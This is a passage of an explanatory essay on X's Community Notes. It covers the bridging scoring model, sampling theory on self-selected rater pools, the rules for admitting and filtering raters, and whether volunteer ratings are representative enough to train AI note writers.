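# Who supplies the ratings: how representative volunteer rater pools are, and whether they make an AI training signal more legitimate

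## How volunteer ratings become a score and a training signal

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X attach short explanatory notes to posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and an algorithm uses the ratings to determine whether everyone on X sees it. Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the system as Birdwatch in January 2021 and renamed it Community Notes in November 2022. Meta has run a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads since 2025. People who enrol are called contributors, contributors who rate other people's notes are raters, and the rater pool is everyone whose ratings can count towards a decision.

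In July 2025 X began accepting notes that outside developers generate with AI. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI writers produced 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Only people can rate notes, so the volunteers now rate a great deal of machine-written text, and developers can use those ratings to train the systems that write it. Who these volunteers are and whom they can represent therefore matters more than it did in 2021.

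### From proposal to verdict

Suppose someone posts a two-year-old video of a bombing as footage of a current war. A contributor writes a note that gives the video's date and links to a source. At first, only other contributors see the note. They can rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software stores as 1, 0.5 and 0.

Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and can move to "Currently Rated Helpful" or "Currently Rated Not Helpful". A note rated helpful is published, meaning that it appears under the post for all users. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X recalculates the scores every hour, holds a successful note back for a short preview period, and locks a note's status two weeks after the note is created.

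Most notes never leave the starting status, "Needs More Ratings". R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think tank's evaluation of seven months of data, found that X published 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones, and that the vast majority of both never received enough ratings for a final determination. The status name is a little misleading, because a note with hundreds of ratings also keeps it if its score falls between the two cut-offs. It therefore covers both notes that hardly anyone rated and notes that raters could not agree on.

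### The model behind the score

The simplest rule would be to count approvals, and Birdwatch began that way. Until 28 February 2022, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. A large enough faction could get its own notes published under that rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by the Twitter team, set out the replacement, which scores a note by the approval it wins from people who usually disagree. This is bridging. The model predicts each rating as a sum:

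predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean reflects how readily raters in general answer "helpful", and the rater intercept reflects how lenient one rater is compared with the others. The rater factor is a positive or negative number that represents the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor places the note on the same scale. The model multiplies the two factors, so it predicts a better rating when their signs match and a worse one when they differ. The note intercept captures approval that the other terms can't explain, and it is the main quantity that decides whether a note is published. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) similarly gives three possible explanations for a "helpful" rating: the rater may be lenient, the rater and the note may share a bias, or the note may truly be helpful.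 The note intercept is meant to isolate the third.

The software adjusts all these numbers together to bring its predictions close to the ratings people actually gave. It minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times larger, the software attributes a note's popularity mostly to shared viewpoint when viewpoint and real quality would explain it equally well. For example, if raters with a factor of −1 all score a note 0.7 above the global mean, and nobody from the other side has rated it, the fit with the smallest penalty credits about 0.58 of the surplus to viewpoint and only 0.12 to the note intercept. The intercept can rise much further only if raters from the other side like the note too.

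Wojcik and colleagues set the note intercept threshold at 0.40 for "Currently Rated Helpful" and at −0.08 for "Currently Rated Not Helpful". *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the lower threshold as −0.05. X now also requires a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5, as well as some minimum counts.

### Two notes with the same average

An invented example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose the global mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and their past ratings place them on either side A, with a rater factor of −1, or side B, with a factor of +1. Ten people rate each note.

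| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | 9 helpful | 5 helpful |
| Side B | 1 not helpful | 4 helpful, 1 not helpful |
| Average rating | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Note intercept | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both notes have 90% approval, so the old rule would have published both. To fit the partisan note's ratings, the model must predict 1 for side A and 0 for side B. The midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting the global mean of 0.3 leaves a note intercept of 0.2, below the 0.40 threshold. For the bridging note, the predictions are 1 and 0.8 and the midpoint is 0.9, so the intercept is 0.6, which is above the threshold.

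The lone objector from side B lowers the partisan note's midpoint as much as nine supporters raise it. Bridging therefore keeps a side with few raters from being outvoted, but it also gives those few raters a lot of influence. If they aren't typical of their side, the score will be skewed.

This arithmetic leaves out the penalties, and for notes with few ratings they are large. Laprevotte calculates that under X's current settings they act like about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness on every note:

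note intercept = average leftover approval × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings. With ten ratings, the bridging note's 0.6 shrinks to 0.32 and the note stays unpublished. It would need 18 ratings of the same quality to pass. Among 529,847 real notes that met every condition of the core model except the intercept, Laprevotte found 178,783, about a third, whose ratings were favourable enough but too few. Another "helpful" rating from someone on the note's own side can lower the intercept, because viewpoint then explains more of the note's appeal.

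The live system is more complicated than the formula because X runs several other models alongside the core one. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, only 59.2% of published notes meet both of the core model's main conditions, on intercept and factor. Outsiders can attempt such reconstructions because X releases the code, the notes and the ratings.

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether people outside the rater pool find the notes that bridging selects helpful by surveying randomly sampled Twitter users, excluding contributors. In December 2021, Democrats found these notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes selected by the baseline methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. Respondents who saw the bridging notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than respondents who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes selected by the supermajority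 rule. These results call for some caution because the company was testing its own product and used the December survey to choose among candidate algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's performance. In April 2022, with new notes and a bar for inclusion below the publication threshold, the reduction was 26%.

### What "diverse" means here

The bridging model has no political data, although people often describe bridging as agreement between left and right. *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the people who built the system (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), explains that the model looks for notes on which raters who have disagreed in the past now agree, and that it identifies those raters purely from their rating histories. A contributor's note from October 2023, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023), quotes X's guide as saying that X neither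 asks about nor uses location, gender or political affiliation, and ignores whom people follow and what they post. Meta's version also relies only on rating history, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

So "diverse" refers only to how contributors have rated notes, not to who they are. When Twitter changed the rule in 2022, it told contributors in a banner that a status now required "agreement between contributors who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings". A retired farmer in Brazil and a student in Ohio count as one viewpoint if they have rated the same notes the same way, and two sisters who share a flat count as two if they have disagreed on every note.

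Much of what the rater factor captures may well be politics, but Bertani and colleagues warn against reading it as a direct measure of ideology, because it can reflect any consistent pattern of disagreement in the ratings. The factor is also a single number, but Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, find a second line of disagreement in the data, which they interpret as trust in institutions.

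### From score to training signal

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further on human judgements. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, hired annotators read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score, and a larger gap between two scores means that an annotator is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training uses the scores as a reward signal to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. In its basic form, this method works much like a vote, because an answer that 60% of annotators prefer gets the higher score regardless of who the other 40% are.

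A bridging score could replace the developer's preference data. Volunteers would rate AI-written notes, the algorithm would compute a note intercept for each, and training would push the AI writer towards notes with high intercepts. Since ratings arrive slowly and many notes attract few, a developer would probably also want a model that predicts how volunteers will rate a note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes an early, related method called Supernotes, in which a language model drafts several notes, a second model estimates how a simulated jury of diverse raters would judge them, and the best-scoring draft is selected. Researchers have since proposed training AI writers directly on community feedback, and X has its own AI writer.

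After such a swap, the developer no longer chooses the raters. Volunteers decide for themselves whether to join, what to rate and how often. Any slant in the pool then also affects notes on posts that no volunteer has seen, because the AI writes those notes using what it learned from the volunteers' ratings.

### What "representative" can mean

Whether the pool is representative depends on which population it should represent. For a feature on X, the obvious candidate is the users of X. The people affected by the notes are a different group, as Meta's rules show. Meta currently publishes notes only in the United States, where its active contributors live, while it tests the system in sixteen Latin American countries. But a post from anywhere can receive a note if Americans can see it. A Kenyan journalist with American readers can therefore receive a note on a post and have no say in it beyond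 the right to request a review. A third candidate is the general public, including people who use no social network. They have a stronger claim to be represented once the ratings train an AI system whose output is used beyond the platform.

A pool can also match a population in one respect but not another, such as having the right balance of parties but hardly anyone over sixty. Bridging can compensate for lopsided numbers only along the line of disagreement it has inferred, as in the example above, where nine raters from one side could not give the partisan note a high score. Suppose instead that older readers find a note confusing, nine raters in ten are young, and age is unrelated to the rater factor. The model has no term for the age difference, so it treats the older raters' objections as noise, and the note intercept comes out close to the young majority's view.

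The answer also depends on the stage examined. Not everyone who joins goes on to rate, and many ratings never enter the final score, because X filters out raters who have too few ratings or who match the eventual verdicts too poorly. Bertani and colleagues report that 6,155 people rated English-language notes between July 2021 and February 2022, and the scoring model retained 2,196 of them. Over the following seven months, the number of people rating doubled to 12,813, but the model retained 2,171. A survey of everyone who signed up would therefore have described a much larger group than the people whose ratings counted.

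Raters also choose which notes to rate from those on posts that their feeds happen to show them. X partly offsets this by occasionally showing users notes at random and marking the resulting ratings. Excluding ratings of "somewhat helpful", Laprevotte found that 90.8% of these marked ratings on X's published notes were favourable. Although random display removes raters' choice of which notes to see, they still decide whether to rate them.

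## What sampling theory says about raters who choose themselves

Pollsters met this problem in 1936, when the magazine *Literary Digest* surveyed Americans by mail about that year's presidential election. It received more than two million replies and predicted a landslide for the Republican, Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), recount that the replies came mostly from the magazine's subscribers and from owners of cars and telephones, who included too few of Roosevelt's core supporters. George Gallup and other pollsters came reasonably close to the actual result with far smaller representative samples.

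The Community Notes pool is about half the size of the *Digest*'s. Andreou and Sirivianos counted 1,067,909 raters in X's public data of June 2026, after removing people with fewer than ten ratings. How much we can learn about everyone else from a million raters depends on how they became raters, and an exact formula describes this relationship.

### Meng's identity

Suppose someone wants to know what share of X's users would find a note helpful, but has ratings only from volunteers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the gap between the volunteers' average and the population's average is always a product of three quantities:

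error of the sample mean = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. For a yes-or-no question, σ is largest, at 0.5, when people are evenly divided. The correlation between taking part and the answer is ρ, which is zero if people who like the note and people who don't are equally likely to take part.

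To prove the formula, let R be 1 for people who take part and 0 for those who don't, and let G be a person's answer. The volunteers' average is the population average of R × G divided by f, the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation between R and G times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f) / f), so the error is the correlation times √((1 − f) / f) times the standard deviation of G. The proof assumes that people's recorded answers are what they really think, but it assumes nothing about why they took part.

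Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny, typically about 0.00004 in a population of 500 million. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size as long as someone has stirred it. When people choose whether to take part, nothing ensures that ρ stays small.

### What a million volunteers are worth

The formula can also express the quality of a self-selected pool as an effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. A random sample of n people has a mean squared error of about σ²/n. The pool's squared error is ρ² × σ² × (1 − f)/f. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

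effective sample size ≈ (f / (1 − f)) / ρ²

If Community Notes has 1.07 million raters and, as an illustration, 500 million users, f is 0.00214. We can set ρ to 0.005, the size of the correlation Meng estimated for Donald Trump's supporters in a large online survey before the 2016 US election. That correlation arose because they were slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice. The effective sample size is then 0.00214 / 0.000025, or about 86. A million volunteers would tell us as much about the average user's opinion as 86 users picked at random, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Calculated from the raw number of raters, the margin would be 0.1 points.

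ρ can't get very large when so few people take part, so even a correlation of 0.005 matters. If users are evenly divided on a note, the maximum here is about 0.046, reached only if every rater likes the note. A ρ of 0.005 means that about 24 in every 10,000 users who like the note are raters, compared with 19 in every 10,000 who don't. That difference makes 50% approval look like 55.4%. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same proportions would still give 55.4%, so the bigger pool would also be about as accurate as a random sample of 86 people. But its apparent margin of error would shrink, which is why Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

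The figure of 86 is not a measurement, because it depends on an assumed value of ρ. If ρ were 0.001, the pool would be as informative as a random sample of about 2,100 people, and if it were 0.01, only 21. Nobody can calculate ρ from the ratings alone, because they contain no information about what non-raters think. Meng could calculate it for Trump's supporters only because the election later revealed the true result. The correlation also varies from note to note, and is probably much smaller for a note about a cryptocurrency scam than for one about immigration.

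Most of the million raters also never rate a given note, and the median note in Andreou and Sirivianos's data has 37 ratings. With 37 randomly chosen users, the margin of error would be about 16 points. If the 37 were drawn at random from a pool with the slant above, their average would be about as accurate as that of 26 random users, so for a single note chance error is a bigger problem than the slant. Over millions of notes the slant becomes the bigger problem, because chance errors largely cancel out and a shared slant does not, so an AI note writer trained on the whole collection would learn it.

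### The vaccine surveys

Very large surveys can rarely be checked against a true answer. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

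| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

The official figure fell within the Axios–Ipsos survey's margin of error in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021.

Unlike the *Digest*'s open poll, the Facebook survey invited a random sample of users every day. Its self-selection came from who used Facebook and who chose to reply. People with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the survey's weighted sample, and this group was less likely to be vaccinated. Ipsos, by contrast, recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to people who had none at home.

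The Ipsos panel's small size does not explain its accuracy. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two missed the official figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) found statistically significant errors in 29 of 34 vaccination surveys, 24 of which were too high. But a bigger survey has done worse elsewhere too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) reports that in India the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, was wrong by 37 points on average, while a survey with 2,700 was wrong by 14.

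Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the American Facebook survey, disputed these implications in *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the paper. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination but pointed out that Meng's identity concerns only population averages. They had designed the survey to detect trends and compare places, and an error that raises every state's figure by the same amount doesn't change how the states rank. For ranking the states by vaccination rate in late March 2021, they calculated that the survey did as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people, and by that summer as well as one of 15,000 to 20,000.

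This objection is fair, and it matters here because X uses ratings to separate better notes from worse ones, which is closer to ranking than to estimating an average. If volunteers were more generous than other users by the same amount on every note, they would still put the notes in the right order. But a rater pool's slant probably depends on the subject. A pool with few religious people may judge notes about football as everyone else would and notes about religion quite differently.

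The calculation also assumes that the goal is to learn what the population thinks. If the goal is accuracy, volunteers who know how to trace a video's origin could do better than a perfectly random sample. Sampling theory can be used to estimate how much the volunteers' ratings differ from the public's, but not to determine which are right.

### What bridging repairs and what it cannot

Bridging avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rely on the pool's average. To see which part, suppose there are three groups and, for simplicity, that bridging requires a note to win majority approval from every group in the pool.

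| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Share of rater pool | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Like the first note | 90% | 20% | not known |
| Like the second note | 70% | 70% | 10% |

In the pool, 76% of raters approve of the first note (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%), so a simple vote would publish it. Bridging rejects it because only 20% of group B like it, and more volunteers from group A wouldn't change that. Bridging therefore corrects for unequal group sizes when both groups are in the pool.

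The second note passes because 70% of both A and B like it. Nine in ten members of group C would object, but none of them are raters, so no analysis of the ratings can reveal their objection. The note would also win a vote of the whole population, with 64% approval. But bridging is supposed to offer more than a majority vote does, by giving some assurance that people who usually disagree could all accept the note. If C had been in the pool as a third group, the note would have failed.

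This example simplifies the real algorithm, which has no list of groups and no majority rule. Real groups are also seldom completely absent. If enough members of group C joined, their objections could stop a note even if C differed from the other groups in a way the model's single scale doesn't capture. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on this second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse. Even so, only people in the pool can lower a note's approval.

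Bridging also treats each side's volunteers as representative of that side. Suppose 40% of group B like a third note, but B's volunteers are unusually open to the other side's arguments, so 60% of them like it. If A likes it too, the note is published even though most of B don't like it. Meng's identity applies within each side as well as to the whole pool.

### Weighting, and why this pool cannot use it

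Pollsters usually correct unrepresentative samples by weighting, or counting underrepresented people more heavily. Wang and colleagues showed how much weighting can achieve even when a sample is extremely unrepresentative. They ran a daily poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The unweighted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

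The first time people took part, the poll asked for their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The possible combinations of these eight traits divide the electorate into 176,256 cells, such as young, white, moderate Democrats with a college degree in Ohio who had voted for Barack Obama. Many cells had few respondents or none, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated support for Obama in each cell partly from people in similar cells. They then averaged the cells according to their size in the electorate, which they took from exit polls of the 2008 election:

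population estimate = sum of (cell size × estimated support in cell) / sum of cell sizes

The estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Obama's actual share of the two-party vote. For women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox players, the estimate was within one point of the 2012 exit poll.

The method works only if the people who take part resemble the others in their cell. That is plausible for voting, since party and past vote are strong predictors of how people vote. But the Census Bureau weighted its vaccine survey by age, sex, race, education and state, and the estimate was still off by 14 percentage points. Meng shows that weights can reduce ρ, but rarely to the level of a random sample, and that very unequal weights add error.

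Community Notes can't even weight its ratings, because weighting requires knowing each rater's traits and how common those traits are in the population. Both X's system and Meta's use only rating histories. Outsiders can't easily learn the traits either, since the notes in Birdwatch Archive identify their writers only by a long string of letters and digits. In the three-group example, a platform that knew who belonged to A and B could correct the first note's 76% to 55%, the average for two groups of equal size. But without any raters from C, it would have to guess that group's opinion.

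The algorithm calculates a rater factor for everyone who rates enough notes, and X could in principle weight by that factor. But it would need to know how the factor is distributed among users who have never rated a note, and there is no census of that.

The lack of records also makes changes over time hard to interpret. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues re-examined the large poll swings of the 2012 campaign, especially around the first debate, and found that the mix of people answering changed more than how people intended to vote. If one party's supporters rate fewer notes after a bad week, note scores may likewise move without anyone having changed their mind.

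A platform can instead invite raters at random, as X does, but the Facebook vaccine survey also began with random invitations.

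## Who can join, and what is known about who does

X also admits new contributors by random draw, but only from people who have applied. In testimony to Canada's parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, a representative of X described a "fair and randomized process" that lets people in every week. A random draw from the applicants will resemble the applicants, so any differences between applicants and non-applicants will carry over into the pool. Other selection happens before and after the draw, and some of it can be counted using X's public data.

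### From user to active rater

Applicants need an account that is at least six months old, a verified phone number and, as Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note, no recent violations of X's rules. The phone requirement may exclude more people than it seems to. In 2022, Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes* specified a number from a "trusted" US carrier. TechCrunch later reported that Twitter had no list of trusted carriers and that many people had complained that their network wasn't eligible. Twitter probably wanted to keep out carriers popular with spammers. But if the rejected carriers mainly serve, say, poorer customers, the rule also skews the pool by income in a way nobody could detect from the ratings.

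Admission hasn't always been purely random. For the 2021 pilot, Twitter planned to draw accounts at random if too many people applied, but to give priority to recently active accounts, according to TheWrap's *Birdwatch, Twitter’s Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Program, Expects to Admit Up to 100,000 Participants*.

In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford give the best count of people who were admitted and then took part, and they have since updated it with data to June 2026. The table combines their figures with those of Andreou and Sirivianos, who counted ratings per person in the same month's data.

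| Stage on X | People |
|---|---|
| Eligible | unknown |
| Applied | unknown |
| Had written or rated at least one note | 1,408,000 |
| Had at least 10 ratings | 1,070,000 |
| Had at least 20 ratings | 880,000 |
| Had at least 50 ratings | 600,000 |
| Had at least 100 ratings | 380,000 |
| Wrote or rated in the past month | 605,000 |
| Wrote a note in a typical month | 40,000 |
| Passed X's filter on raters | unknown |

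About a quarter of the people who ever took part have fewer than ten ratings, and only 27% have reached a hundred. The first figure is slightly too high because Andreou and Sirivianos left out notes with fewer than five ratings. Rating is far more common than writing, with roughly fifteen people active each month for every one who writes.

It's less clear how many people enrolled and then did nothing. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that almost 1.3 million people have enrolled and more than 280,000 have written a note. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues give nearly the same number, 1,280,000, for people who had written or rated notes by December 2025. Mantzarlis worked on both, so the two figures may be the same count described differently.

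### Whose ratings count

A new contributor's ratings don't count straight away. The rules in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, documentation that dates from 2024, require at least ten ratings on notes that have five or more ratings each. This gives the software something to compare with other people's ratings. Contributors must also have a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66:

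rater helpfulness = (matches − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / valid ratings

A rating is valid if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first received a status other than "Needs More Ratings". The note must also have ended up as either helpful or not helpful. A match is a valid rating that agrees with that outcome. Someone with 30 valid ratings and 20 matches scores 0.67 and passes, while someone with 19 matches scores 0.63 and doesn't. Rating even one note as helpful when other raters overwhelmingly mark it as harassment or abuse subtracts ten matches, so a person with 29 matches out of 30 would fail.

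Contributors who also write notes keep their influence as raters only if the share of their notes that ended up helpful is at least five times the share that ended up not helpful, and their notes' average score is at least 0.05.

X may have changed these thresholds since 2024. The filter is meant to give more weight to people who can tell which notes will appeal across viewpoints, and to make manipulation harder. Because it excludes everyone without a valid rating, it also selects for people who look at notes soon after they are written. Someone who opens X only at weekends and rates older notes may never qualify.

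The filter is also harder on severe raters than on generous ones. Among the notes written since January 2024 that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues analysed, 9.4% ended up helpful, 3.5% ended up not helpful, and 87.1% still needed more ratings. Only notes that ended up helpful or not helpful affect a rater's score, and 73% of those were helpful. Someone who rated a random selection of them "helpful" without reading any would therefore match 73% of the outcomes and pass, unless the penalty for abusive notes made them fail, while someone who rejected all of them would match 27%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because real raters don't see a random selection.

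A more serious problem is that the filter can exclude viewpoints that are rare in the pool. In the three-group example above, groups A and B liked a note that nine in ten members of group C would have rejected. Suppose a few members of C join. They rate such notes "not helpful", but A and B outnumber them, and X publishes the notes. The newcomers' scores fall, and once they drop below 0.66, the second round of scoring ignores their ratings. Group C could then have members among the contributors but none whose ratings help decide which notes X publishes. The filter can't distinguish these people from a faction that rejects accurate notes out of loyalty, because both disagree with the outcomes.

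There is no recent count of how many people the filter removes. The model retained a small share of raters in the period that Bertani and colleagues studied, but the pool has since grown about a hundredfold, so that share may be different now.

### How Meta admits contributors

Meta's entry rules resemble X's. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account that is in good standing and more than six months old. Meta defines good standing as no violations of its most serious policies, such as those on terrorism and fraud, and no repeated violations of the others, so a single minor breach doesn't disqualify anyone. Contributors also need either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, so a person whose number fails verification may still be able to join. As on X, a contributor's ratings begin to count after they have made ten.

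In a 2025 request for advice from its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, Meta said that it admits people from a waitlist gradually and at random. It gave security as the reason, since a group that signs up together to attack or defend particular posts can't count on getting in together. Random admission is not intended to make contributors resemble users and would not have that effect.

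One difference is that Meta lets Facebook Pages, including those of businesses, sign up as contributors, so its raters may not all be individual citizens. Outsiders can't produce a table like the one above for Meta, which is still working out how to share information about its system's performance.

### What the public data leave out

X publishes far more data than Meta does, but almost none of it describes the contributors. DDIA's *A deep dive into X’s Community Notes report*, an analysis of 1.76 million notes in 55 languages, found that the files contain no contributor demographics, geographic information or language tags. A typical enrolment record, reproduced in Birdwatch Archive's *Enrollment Status Change*, consists of an anonymous identifier, the contributor's status, the number of successful ratings they still need before they can write notes, two timestamps and a "modeling population".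 The modeling population is the closest thing to a location, since X assigns some raters to modelling groups by region, country or language, but these groups are much too broad to describe a person.

The records are also becoming harder to study. Andreou and Sirivianos used 212.9 million ratings from X's data release of 14 June 2026. The release of 5 July had only 55.7 million ratings that met the same conditions, from about half as many raters. X keeps only its latest release online, so nobody can download the June release any more.

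Surveys of who uses X or Facebook can't make up for this, because contributors are too small a share of users. Suppose again that X has 500 million users, and that 10% of them, or 50 million, are over 65. Anywhere from none to all of the 1.4 million contributors could then be over 65. If a group makes up a share p of users and contributors make up a share f, the group can make up at most p/f of contributors, or 100% if p/f is greater than one. Here f is 0.28%, so a platform survey sets an upper limit only for groups smaller than 0.28% of users, and such surveys rarely measure groups that small.

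A more useful estimate would require assuming that users of every age, education level and political view are equally likely to volunteer. There's no evidence for that, and the vaccine surveys in the previous section show how badly a similar assumption can fail. Platform surveys are more useful for identifying who cannot be in the pool at all, since random admission won't bring in a group that hardly uses X.

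X's surveys of note quality don't describe the raters either, because Wojcik and colleagues excluded contributors. The surveys measured how American users judged the notes, so we can't use them to learn who chose those notes or what users in Brazil or Japan would have thought of them.

### What contributors say about themselves

That leaves asking contributors directly, which few researchers have done. Yoon, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities Dedicated to Voluntary Misinformation Response*, interviewed eight people, five of them from X. They searched X for #CommunityNotes and wrote to people who described themselves as active contributors, but only one agreed to take part. They found the other four through personal contacts and referrals. All five lived in the United States, and one had worked for X.

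This group had unusually strong ties to the programme. The interviews centred on an invitation-only chat server where early contributors helped each other write notes and discussed the system with the people who built it. Twitter's staff had used members' records on Birdwatch to choose a politically varied group, but participants thought the server still leaned left. One conservative gave this main reason for taking part: "I didn't want [it] to be dominated by one political ideology". Another contributor liked competing for a high score but had become less active after X changed its metrics and reset the numbers.

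The conservative's answer suggests that self-selection can sometimes reduce a slant, because people who believe their side is missing have a reason to join. One interview can't show how often this happens. The effect also depends on people noticing the imbalance and caring about it. Members of a small language community who have never seen a note would not have this reason to join.

Journalists at Columbia University's Tow Center also interviewed contributors for CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). One was Zach Lewis, a 21-year-old software engineer in California who joined after friends took hydroxychloroquine, a drug that some public figures had promoted as a COVID-19 treatment without good evidence. Another, a Norwegian, liked the idea of Community Notes but had left X because of how the platform had changed. The journalists don't state how many contributors they interviewed or how they found them,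 so these examples don't show how common such motives are.

The same investigation suggests that others rate a note because the account it targets asked them to. In March 2025 the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra, which had more than 160,000 subscribers, asked them to rate a note on one of its own X posts "not helpful". The note, which had been public, lost its helpful status about a day later, though this doesn't prove that subscribers' ratings removed it. The reporters found at least twenty other appeals of this kind from that channel and one other.

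The evidence on age, gender and occupation is even thinner. Yoon and colleagues withheld personal details to protect their participants. Outside X, *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) describes interviews with 15 contributors to a similar system on the Chinese network Weibo. Twelve were men, and twelve had verified accounts. Their activity ranged from a single annotation to four or five a week. With so few people, the imbalance may reflect who agreed to an interview as much as who contributes.

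Activity records can at least show when people stop writing notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

One possible explanation is discouragement, since X never publishes most notes. The researchers compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those whose first note scored just below it. These notes should be similar in quality, so a gap in how many newcomers wrote again would suggest that publication affected their decision. Of the 134,525 first-time writers in the sample, 72% wrote at least one more note, but the researchers found no clear sign that publication made writers more likely to continue. The study followed writers, and people who only rate may leave at different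 times and for different reasons.

A survey could connect these records to the people behind them. Princeton University's *Part II*, the consent form for a study led by Jonathan Mayer and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, describes a 25-minute questionnaire about contributors, their experience of Community Notes and their views on current events. The researchers plan to match the answers to each person's public rating history. They could then check whether a rater factor corresponds to party, and whether people with thousands of ratings differ from those with ten. But participants must live in the United States, have completed an earlier part of the study and hand over information from their X accounts in return for a $10 gift card. The survey's participants will therefore also be self-selected, although the rating histories should let the researchers check how much their activity differs from that of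 other contributors.

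## What the rating records show about activity and political leaning

X's public files link each rating to the person who gave it, but don't describe contributors. Researchers can count how many ratings each person gives and, with some outside data, estimate which political side they tend to favour. Findings about people who write notes may not hold for the much larger group whose ratings determine which notes X publishes.

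### A small share of raters gives most of the ratings

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million raters, covering January 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings. The researchers summarise this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes:

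Gini coefficient = average gap between two raters / (2 × average number of ratings)

The gap is the difference between two people's numbers of ratings, averaged over all pairs. The coefficient is 0 if everyone rates equally often and close to 1 if one person does nearly all the rating. Suppose five people give 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 ratings. The average is 4 and the average gap is 4.8 (counting each person's zero gap with themselves), so the coefficient is 4.8 divided by twice the average, or 0.6. As in the real pool, 20% of the people give 80% of the ratings. The real pool's coefficient is higher, at 0.78, because activity also varies a lot within the busiest 20% and among the other 80%.

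Andreou and Sirivianos found a lower figure, 0.718, in the June 2026 data. They left out the roughly 24% of participants with fewer than ten ratings, which makes the group look more equal. If a share q of all raters have almost no ratings, including them changes a coefficient G to about q + (1 − q) × G. Adding the missing 24% back gives 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.718, or about 0.79. The two studies therefore found similar inequality, and their figures differ mainly because only one counts people who barely took part.

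The shares that Andreou and Sirivianos report also show how much the busiest people do:

| Raters, by activity | People | Share of ratings | Average ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
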